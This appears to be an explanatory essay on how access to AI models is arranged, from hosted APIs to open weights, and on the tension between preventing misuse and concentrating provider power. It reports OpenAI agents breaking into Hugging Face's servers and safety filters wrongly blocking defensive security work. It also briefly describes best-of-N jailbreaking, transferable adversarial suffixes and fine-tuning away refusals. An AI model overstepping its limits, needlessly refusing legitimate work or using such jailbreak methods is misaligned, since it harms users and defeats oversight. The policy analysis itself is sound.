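# Misuse prevention and the dispersal of power in the design of access to AI

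## How access to AI models is arranged

An organisation that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide who may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. The choice affects how easily someone can use the model for a cyberattack or to work on a biological weapon. It also affects how much control one company, or a government with authority over that company, has over everyone who relies on the model. The argument over release goes back at least to 2019, when the American company OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, smallest version first, while it studied possible harms.

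### A file and a tool

A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* quotes a definition from the US standards agency NIST, which describes a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's output. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the trained weights contain most of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's cooperation.

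The Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane pointed out in *Structured Access* (2022) that an AI model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the model's file, and they can run it on a suitable computer to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore share the file, or keep it and let others use the model only in certain ways.

Sharing part of the file does not work well as a compromise. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive outputs. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Knowledge of how to run a model serves good and bad purposes alike, so partial disclosure cannot allow only the good ones. A developer also cannot take a file back, and its recipients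 can pass it on, sometimes quickly. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

### From internal use to open weights

In her paper, Solaiman tried to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with a scale. She drew six levels from releases between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an application programming interface (API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Gating is a separate choice, since a developer can screen the users of either a hosted or a downloadable model. The Institute for Security and Technology's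 *How Does Access Impact Risk*, also published in 2023, made "gated downloadable access" its own level.

Five arrangements cover most of what companies were doing or proposing in late 2026.

In the most closed arrangement, a developer keeps a model for internal use only. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a "research" version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff were debating whether future models of this kind should ever be released. The sources are anonymous, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.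 Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A developer can instead open a model to selected partners. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on these terms on 9 November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' own pages, it is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations get it by passing one of Anthropic's verification programmes, or as enterprise customers through a security product. The usual name for this is tiered access: users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked get wider capabilities or weaker safeguards than the public does. The weights stay with Anthropic throughout. (A provider, in this debate, is the organisation that runs a model and decides who may use it and how.)

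Public hosted access is the form most people know. Users type into a chat window or connect their software to an API, and they never receive a copy of the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 for professional use and for building into other products. Exame reported that six days later the company began offering a conversational version of Sol in its ChatGPT app.

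One model can move between these arrangements within weeks. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 for members of its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the programme vets organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it. In October, Google opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

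Giving the weights to vetted holders is a less settled arrangement. Some customers insist that a model run on infrastructure they control, such as a "sovereign cloud" inside their country's legal borders. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how the company OPAQUE has responded to this demand. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves cryptographically that it meets conditions the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The specification is still in developer preview, so it shows demand for such a scheme more than its adoption. The scheme also cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from the chip.

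Open weights are at the open end of the range of access arrangements. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026, after offering it as a hosted preview earlier that month. Anyone may download, run and modify it. "Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", however. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence allows further training and commercial use, but a firm that wants to sell the model as a service needs a separate agreement.

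A model's position on this scale does not determine how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility, and divides access into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces and the skill they demand) and utility (such as whether the model works well in a user's language). According to the paper, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally, even in compressed form, takes at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 upfront, excluding servers. Mistral's own examples for Large 4 also use eight processors. Renting machines is cheaper at first, and many smaller models run on a personal computer, but most individuals cannot afford to run the largest open models at home.

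A hosted model with a text box requires no special hardware and almost no skill, so people with bad intentions can easily use it too. In a talk on the framework from *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) recalled that an attacker who blew up a Cybertruck in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan.

### Structured access and its two kinds of control

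Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system without giving them a copy of it. He defines it as a controlled interaction between the system and its user, built by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls must prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and keep the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order and then send the customer the DNA sequence but not the printing equipment.

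Use controls govern who may use a system, for what, and with which capabilities switched on. Some are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests or adds a filter that checks its outputs, while others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

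Controls on modifying and reproducing a model protect the controls on its use. A person who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it no longer refuses requests, so developers withhold the weights and secure their servers. A person without the weights can try to build a substitute by training a new model on a hosted model's answers, so developers limit how many requests each user may send.

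In principle, developers can build both kinds of control into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane lists several methods from the research literature, including training a model so that small changes to its weights ruin its performance, and encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. A licence key that expires would also let the developer end access. He still calls this an uphill struggle. The developer cannot see what the user is doing, and a determined attacker with a copy may eventually recover the model.

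Hosting a model removes, or at least reduces, both problems. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, it sorted applications into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could enforce these distinctions because it could monitor how customers used the model and block those who broke the rules. Users had no copy to tamper with, but a developer can still let users fine-tune a hosted model by vetting each change they propose. Shevlane makes an exception for cases such as self-driving cars, which cannot depend on a constant internet connection. He also accepts that outside researchers lose something when they cannot examine a model's internals, and proposes giving approved researchers deeper access through the same hosted interface.

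Three of the provider's abilities under hosted access matter most for safety. Revocation means ending a user's access, or withdrawing a model or one of its capabilities from everyone. Usage monitoring means having software or people inspect prompts, outputs and account behaviour for forbidden use. Updatable safeguards are filters, refusals and rules that the provider can change after people have started using the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects such abilities to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. A provider that can withdraw or restrict a model later does not have to predict every harm in advance.

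CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case that involved all three abilities. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company could see the activity because the model ran under its own oversight. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. How much of this a developer can still do depends on who holds the weights.

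| Who holds the weights | Revocation | Usage monitoring | Updatable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | At any time, for one user or for all | The provider can inspect every request | Changes reach every user at once |
| Vetted outside holders | By contract, expiring licence or refusal of a decryption key | Mostly what the holder agrees to report | Only if the holder installs them or the key depends on them |
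| Anyone | Download sites can remove the files, but existing copies remain | None over copies on private hardware | New versions only, which users may ignore |

Models with open weights can still have safeguards. A hospital or bank that runs one can filter its outputs and monitor its own staff. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations that they may have to do so. But the original developer can no longer impose safeguards on a user who does not want them.

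### Two aims

People who design access to AI commonly want to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause serious harm. The debate centres on cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders trying to repair them and attackers trying to exploit them. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It reports from its own testing that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but a refusal rate for the published version is weak evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. In biology, people worry that AI tools will make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. In response, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to specialised biological models.

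Misuse in this sense requires a person who intends harm. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The models behind the attack were unreleased, according to Mills. The break-in was a failure to control the models themselves, and restricting which customers may log in would not have prevented it.

The other aim is to disperse power, so that no single company or government can decide alone who may use AI and for what. Solaiman's 2023 paper names concentrated power as one of the most prominent reasons for giving outsiders access, because otherwise a few wealthy organisations shape how the systems behave and where the field goes. Hugging Face had a small experience of depending on such organisations while it investigated the break-in. CBS News reports that safeguards on leading closed models wrongly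 flagged its defensive work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

Dispersing power over AI can mean letting many people use it for their own purposes, or giving them a share in deciding how it may be used. Shevlane treats these as two separate meanings of the word "democratization". A popular hosted chatbot can provide the first without the second, since its users have no vote on the provider's rules. People who download open weights are free of those rules and can decide how to use their own copies, but they have no say over how others use theirs. An exit option falls between the two. Users have one if they can move to another model, or run one independently, when a provider cuts them off or changes its terms. This limits what a provider can impose, though it gives users no vote.

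When Mistral released Large 4, Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, described the conflict between preventing misuse and dispersing power. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports him as saying that once a model is out, it is "impossible to contain access". Nobody can then cut off a criminal who has downloaded the model or a hospital that depends on it. With hosted access, the provider can cut off the criminal, but it can also cut off the hospital, by its own choice or on a government's orders. Can one access regime stop the gravest misuse without leaving a single company or government to decide who may use AI?

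## Why the controls that stop misuse also give the provider power

A provider can revoke accounts, monitor text and update the safeguards on model behaviour, and it has to judge which accounts, text and behaviour are malicious. How much power this gives the provider depends on what each control technically allows it to do and what it has promised not to do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms and policies are fairly explicit about both.

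### Revocation

Every request to a hosted model arrives with credentials, either a login or an API key (a secret code that identifies the customer's software). The provider's server checks them before it runs the model. The provider can revoke access by marking the account as suspended, which makes the next request fail.

Providers often take milder steps before cutting off access. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules, and for API customers it links the warnings to the amount of forbidden use across the whole account. It can then slow, limit, suspend or end access. Banned users may appeal. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, emails a customer once it has confirmed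 abuse under its *Abuse monitoring* process. It typically gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem first, except in severe or repeated cases.

Revoking access works best against people who need a model for a long time, such as attackers targeting one company's network after another. It does little against someone who already has the answer they wanted or who opens a new account under another name.

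Anthropic's written policy now requires less evidence before the company can cut off a user. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy* allowed this "if we learn that you have violated" the rules, while the current version allows it "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks changes in company terms, dates the latest rewrite to 12 November 2026. There is a good safety reason to act on suspicion, since an attacker can do a lot of damage while the provider waits for proof. But more lawful users could lose access under this standard, because more of them will look suspicious than guilty.

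Providers can cut off customers for several reasons unrelated to misuse. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may end a business customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may suspend the customer at once if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service, or that serving the customer would materially raise its costs. It may also do so if a supplier cuts off something it needs, so a cloud company can indirectly cut off Anthropic's customers. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. For individual users, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow suspension if the company determines that their use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else.

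Such clauses are common. ConductAtlas quotes one that lets the scooter-hire company Lime refuse any user for any reason. Someone Lime refuses can take the bus, but a firm that has built its software around one model may need months to replace that model.

Anthropic also forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI forbids using its outputs to develop competing models. These rules have a safety purpose, because a rival could copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. But they also apply to rivals whose products are harmless, and they make it harder for customers to leave, because customers are not allowed to use the strongest hosted models to build an alternative.

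It can be hard to tell a safety rule from a commercial one. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on the model, although a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably have been acceptable. In late 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. Customers had no way to check whether OpenAI had written the rule to keep the market for itself, and the release of ChatGPT doesn't show that it had.

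### Usage monitoring

To monitor for abuse, OpenAI by default keeps logs on API customers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "possible malware". When a classifier flags something, a person may look at it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes human review for the company's most capable models. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

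Anthropic says it keeps the data because a classifier that checks each request as it arrives would miss attacks that are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and any one of them may look like a clumsy question. A state's espionage campaign can likewise consist of requests that each resemble ordinary programming. To find such patterns, software has to compare requests with one another. I think this argument is sound, but it means that the provider cannot confine monitoring to suspicious users, because it has to examine everyone to learn who is suspicious.

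A month of a company's prompts can contain its source code, negotiating position and product plans. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the concerns about APIs, especially for customers who enter proprietary material. Contracts limit what a provider may do with this material. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, classify customers' content as confidential, forbid the company to train models on it, and restrict it to staff and advisers who need it. Eligible organisations can get audit logs of access to their data, but other customers would struggle to find out if somebody broke these rules.

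The same terms let Anthropic disclose a customer's content when a law or a court order requires it. The company must then tell the customer, unless the law expressly prohibits it. A government can therefore sometimes learn what a customer has asked a model without the customer knowing. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) confirms that law enforcement requests may cover the content of conversations.

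A dispute in 2026 showed how far customers can bargain over monitoring. Some businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. In June, Anthropic said in *Covered Models* that these customers would have to accept 30 days of storage to use its strongest models on any cloud platform, or else stay with older models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company changed course less than three months later, after enterprise customers objected. By November, Anthropic was offering eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for their internal applications and introducing a scheme that would let them keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they controlled. But 30 days remained the default, and Anthropic may modify or withdraw the temporary option.

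OpenAI keeps similar discretion. Customers need its approval for zero retention, and it can rule that out for particular models and customers if it gives written notice in advance. It may then store what its classifiers flag and have people read it, where it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. Large customers evidently have some leverage over these terms. Individual subscribers have much less. Anthropic was already storing their conversations before June, and the concessions did not extend to them.

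Even zero retention has an exception. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company keeps suspect images for manual review because the law obliges it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Few people would object to that duty, but a legislature could require providers to use the same process to report on other subjects.

### Updatable safeguards

The provider usually controls several layers between a user's prompt and the answer on the screen. These can include the model, standing instructions added to each request, and classifiers that check the prompt or the answer. If a new jailbreak starts to circulate online, the provider's staff can collect examples, adjust a classifier or retrain the model, test the change and switch it on for every user. This helps against misuse that nobody foresaw at launch.

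Customers may not notice such changes. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the model behind an interface can change without notice, and that hidden filters can mislead users about how well the model itself performs. Someone who runs a model locally keeps the same version. A customer whose answers have become slightly worse may never find out, unlike one who has been suspended. This makes updatable safeguards the easiest of the provider's controls to abuse without being noticed. A provider could use the methods that block jailbreaks to make a model recommend the provider's own products, avoid criticism of a politician or give weaker help to people working on a rival system.

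The rules providers write for users do not necessarily restrict the providers. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. The policy covers those who submit inputs to the company's products, so it would not stop Anthropic from changing Claude's filters at a government's request, though laws or other commitments might.

Real-time filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It may also agree different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. These exceptions make strict filters interfere less with legitimate work, but they also leave a company to decide which scientists and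 governments get more from the model.

Providers can revise their own terms. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately to respond to a change in the law. OpenAI gives individual users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, while other changes take effect when it posts them. Users who disagree with a change must stop using the service. Because a provider can rewrite its promises in a month, they protect customers more from sudden changes than from a settled decision to treat them differently.

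### The false-alarm problem

To avoid most of this by using its powers only on malicious users, a provider would first have to identify them, which is very hard for rare forms of misuse. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

A hosted model has 100 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 90 malicious users and misses 10. It also flags 0.1 per cent of 99,999,900 innocent people, which is about 100,000. If N is the number of users, m the number who are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

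share of flagged users who are malicious = dm / (dm + f(N − m))

Here, 90 of the roughly 100,090 people the detector flags are misusers, or about one in 1,100. If the provider bans everyone flagged, nearly everyone it bans will be innocent, but if it bans nobody, the detector is useless.

Even if a better detector cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent people alongside the 90 malicious ones. To flag no more innocent people than malicious ones, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million innocent users. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss more malicious users.

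The difficulty arises because the malicious users are so rare. If one per cent of the 100 million users were sending spam, the same detector would correctly flag 900,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,000 others, so about 90 per cent of its flags would be right. Automatic enforcement is therefore much more defensible against spam than against the rare user working on a biological weapon.

Human review can reduce these errors. Reviewing 100,090 users at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine people working full time for a year. If the reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent users, about 1,000 would remain, alongside at most 90 malicious ones. Real investigators can do better by combining several signals, but someone still has to read private conversations, decide how much doubt to tolerate and choose what happens to people who may have done nothing wrong.

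Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the number of appeals. These percentages are not false-alarm rates for dangerous misuse, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country, and many people with a good case may never appeal. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

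### The trade-off as an argument

The conflict between preventing misuse and dispersing power can be put as a short argument:

1. Stopping misuse after a model is supplied requires that someone can refuse, watch or alter its use.
2. Whoever can do this to misusers can do it to anyone.
3. Under hosted access, the provider holds that ability.

A provider that can stop misuse under hosted access can also refuse, watch or alter lawful use. Even a scrupulous provider has this ability, and it may later get new owners or receive a government order. How much power the ability gives a provider depends on how easily customers can leave. A provider has little hold over a customer who can quickly switch to an equally good model.

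A provider needs control over how people use a model only to stop misuse that nobody has prevented by other means. A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training, or delay release until defenders have prepared. Other people can block the later steps of an attack. DNA companies can screen orders, for example, and Shevlane mentions calls for manufacturers to build locks into DNA-printing machines to prevent them from printing dangerous sequences. Screening lets a DNA company refuse an order, but it doesn't let the company read a customer's business plans or stop them writing an essay.

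These measures have limits. Removing knowledge from a model also keeps it from vaccine researchers. Controls outside the model work best when an attacker needs something scarce or physical. Someone planning a biological attack usually does, but someone attacking a computer network may need little more than another computer.

It is hard to dispute that a provider has the technical means to treat anyone as it treats misusers, but it is less clear that it can do so without consequences. A law could require the provider to give reasons, allow a prompt appeal to an outside body and pay compensation for wrongful cut-offs. Some limits can also be technical. For instance, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to let software look for misuse while customers keep their zero-retention protections and control the storage.

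Rules of this kind have to let the provider act quickly, because advance notice and a long appeal help an attacker as much as they help a hospital. A workable law would probably let the provider suspend access first and justify the decision afterwards, which makes the quality of the appeal very important. Under Anthropic's current commercial terms, the parties to a dispute try to settle it informally for up to 45 days before either can go to arbitration, which is too long for a hospital that has lost a model it uses every day.

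Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent civil-society bodies could set the standards for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also suggested a central repository that would host models from many developers, with experts deciding who may use which capabilities. The repository would take this decision away from companies with a commercial interest in it. But its experts could refuse anyone, and it might hold more power than several competing companies do now.

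Dividing these controls among several organisations is more promising than transferring them all to another one. One organisation could hold the usage records, another could decide on suspensions, and a third could hear appeals. Anthropic's plan to let customers hold their own monitoring data is a small step in this direction, although the company keeps the power to cut off their access.

A provider's power to refuse access can also protect people from those who are already powerful. Shevlane notes that a provider could deny its model to a government that wanted to use it for political repression. An arrangement that stopped providers from refusing anyone would remove this protection.

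### Three tests for an access regime

The argument suggests three questions to ask of any arrangement for access.

**Does it stop a malicious user?** The relevant user is determined and will rephrase a refused request, open another account or switch to another model. Stopping only people who state their intentions openly achieves much less. With hosted access, the provider clearly has controls, so the question is how well they work in practice.

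**Can a provider cut off lawful use at will?** A provider acts "at will" if it doesn't have to give a reason that an independent party can check, and if that party can't reverse the decision before serious damage is done. Quietly degrading a model's answers should count as cutting off use, because the customer loses the use of the model either way. By this standard, Anthropic can cut off a business customer on its ordinary commercial terms at will, because it can end the contract without cause after 30 days.

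A government can also restrict the use of AI through the provider. If it outlaws a use, it must find the people who continue and prove each case against them, whereas an order to a provider can reach every affected customer at once. Anthropic's terms bind customers to US export and sanctions law and allow the company to end service immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits that service. A hospital outside the United States may therefore lose a model because of a decision by a government its patients have no vote in electing.

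The answers will often be matters of degree and depend on how many people must agree to a cut-off, how quickly they can act and whether the affected users find out. A change that improves the result on one test can also worsen the result on another. If a state agency alone decided who could use a model, the company could no longer drop customers at will, but the government could cut them off without going through the company.

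## The case for hosted access to dangerous capabilities

Defenders of hosted access can accept that it gives providers power over lawful users. They argue that some AI capabilities are dangerous enough to justify that power, at least for a while, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, while laws and competitors can still reduce a provider's power later. The argument applies to models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Proponents such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcome open weights for models without such capabilities.

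### No sweet spot

Shevlane argues that "how to" information, such as the blueprint of a weapon or the weights of a model, can't be disclosed selectively in the way that facts often can. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing where it keeps them, but the same "how to" knowledge has many uses, some good and some harmful. Shevlane concludes that "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good ends only, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it however they like.

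Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT with a piece of code missing. Shevlane accepts that people who take the trouble to find the code may be more responsible than average, but he calls leaving it out an imprecise and insecure way to control use. A determined attacker would take the trouble too. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, because the smaller versions it published first wrote less convincing fake news but were also worse at most other things.

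Structured access avoids this problem by letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Sometimes people can benefit without using the model at all. DeepMind, for example, at first gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about proteins of the COVID-19 virus rather than the model itself. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug-discovery system that could also design new poisons. A small authorised team could run it, and anyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them.

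Shevlane shows that a developer cannot separate good uses from bad ones by holding back part of a file, but not that a provider can separate them by reading requests. A request to find the flaw in a piece of software may look the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from a thief. The provider can also check who is asking, look at what else they have asked and stop them halfway, but whether that is enough is an empirical question.

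### Release without an undo function

Nobody can recall published weights, and Shevlane thinks this is serious because developers are bad at predicting a technology's effects. Those effects depend on things that change after release, such as what other tools are available and how many people are inclined to misuse the technology. A model that is harmless today might become dangerous next year if someone publishes software that lets it operate laboratory equipment. Giving the weights only to trusted people does not solve the problem, because one of them can leak the file.

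Seger and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the good record of open-source software would carry over to AI. When outsiders find a flaw in open software, its developers can usually write a patch that fixes it completely and send it to users through automatic updates. The researchers expected this to work less well for highly capable models. Developers often struggle to find out why a model misbehaves, so repairs take longer and rarely solve the whole problem. Users also have less reason to install them. A software patch protects the user, but a safety patch for a model often removes a capability, and people who want that capability will keep the old version.

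Publishing the weights also spares attackers the cost of training. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's 2023 open-weight model Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Anyone could then run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few answers from a model, since one critical vulnerability can be enough to disrupt a power grid.

One company's open model can help people get past the safeguards on another company's hosted model. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. This is a reason for caution about open weights, but also evidence that the hosted safeguards of 2023 were fragile.

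Seger and colleagues concluded with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that the weights of certain very capable models ought to stay closed, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before they open a model, including what someone could do by fine-tuning it.
3. They should consider less risky ways to get the same benefits, such as staged release, access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
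4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together when it is safe to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

These recommendations concerned future models. The researchers did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to open, and they thought that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm. They also said that their view that openness would favour attackers was tentative. The words "at least at first" reflect their expectation that some models would become safe to open once society had built better defences.

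### Amodei's position in July 2026

Three years later the argument was about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. American officials talked of sanctions, and dozens of technology companies signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging officials not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei explained why in a post the company published on 27 July 2026.

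He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he thought open weights could carry a higher risk than closed models, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

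To prevent misuse, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed and wherever they come from. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (the danger that a model itself acts against people's intentions). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wrote that people should judge whether open models are more dangerous from the test results rather than in advance.

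Amodei called misuse his secondary concern, after the risk that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States. He also doubted the claim, which he took the open letter to make, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he thought a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps the attackers more, because a defender who has designed a vaccine must still test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Tests before release can only partly settle this, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly a health system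 can vaccinate a country.

The same test would also affect open and hosted models differently. A provider can submit a hosted model with its filters switched on. A fair test of an open model would have to include versions fine-tuned to stop refusing, as Seger and colleagues recommended, because anyone can make one after release. Two models with identical weights could therefore get different results. For the most capable models, mandatory testing with consequences for failure could amount to a ban on open release. It would still be easier to defend than a ban on all open releases, because a regulator would need evidence about each model.

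Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. Without such an agreement, American tests would not stop anyone from downloading an untested model published abroad.

### A few providers and many anonymous holders

Hosted access also gives governments someone to hold legally responsible. Shevlane writes that it gives control to the developer "or those regulating the developer". A government can oversee the developer without having to watch every user, just as it can enforce a drinking age by inspecting shops without having to watch every child.

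Suppose a legislature forbids the use of AI to design toxins. If all capable models are hosted, officials can write to perhaps a dozen companies, demand records of what their customers do, and fine any company that ignores the rule. If thousands of people hold the weights on private machines, officials must first find out who they are, and a copy used to design toxins looks the same as one used for homework.

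Suing the developer after harm occurs is a poor substitute for preventing it. Seger and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish who caused the harm when a malicious person came between the developer and the victim, and that liability cannot be enforced before release. They conclude that only regulation can make a developer comply before it opens a model, but warn that regulation costs more to comply with and that the industry may capture the regulator.

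A regulator can find a large provider more easily than an anonymous user, but finding a company isn't enough to hold it to account. A rich provider can lobby its regulator, and outsiders may not see enough of what it does to object. Shepard and Eastland reported that one proposal taking shape in Washington would create an independent body to vet models with input from industry. Such a body would need the companies' expertise, and supplying it would give them influence over the rules. Having few providers also makes it easier for a government to censor or spy on their customers. The argument from accountability is therefore strongest where the government has to answer to courts and voters.

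### How much danger justifies waiting

Because release is irreversible, it can make sense to host a model first even if it is probably safe. An example with invented units shows how small the chance of danger can be while hosting first still makes sense.

Suppose that open use of a model brings society 10 units of benefit a month. Hosted use brings 7, because some people cannot use the hosted version and its filters block some legitimate work. Security researchers have complained about such blocks on Anthropic's models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The model stays in use for 60 months. With probability p it proves dangerous, in which case it does society 100 units of harm a month if its weights are open. Hosting prevents this harm, and six months of hosting reveal whether the model is dangerous.

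If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected value is:

60 × 10 − p × 60 × 100 = 600 − 6000p

If the developer hosts the model first, society gets 6 × 7 = 42 units in the first six months. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer publishes it, and the remaining 54 months bring 540 units. If it turns out to be dangerous, the developer keeps hosting it, and those months bring 378. The expected value is:

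42 + 540(1 − p) + 378p = 582 − 162p

Waiting loses 18 units if the model is safe and saves 5,820 if it is dangerous. Hosting first is therefore better when p is greater than 18/5838, or about 0.3 per cent. A developer should wait even if it thinks there is only a one in 300 chance that the model is dangerous.

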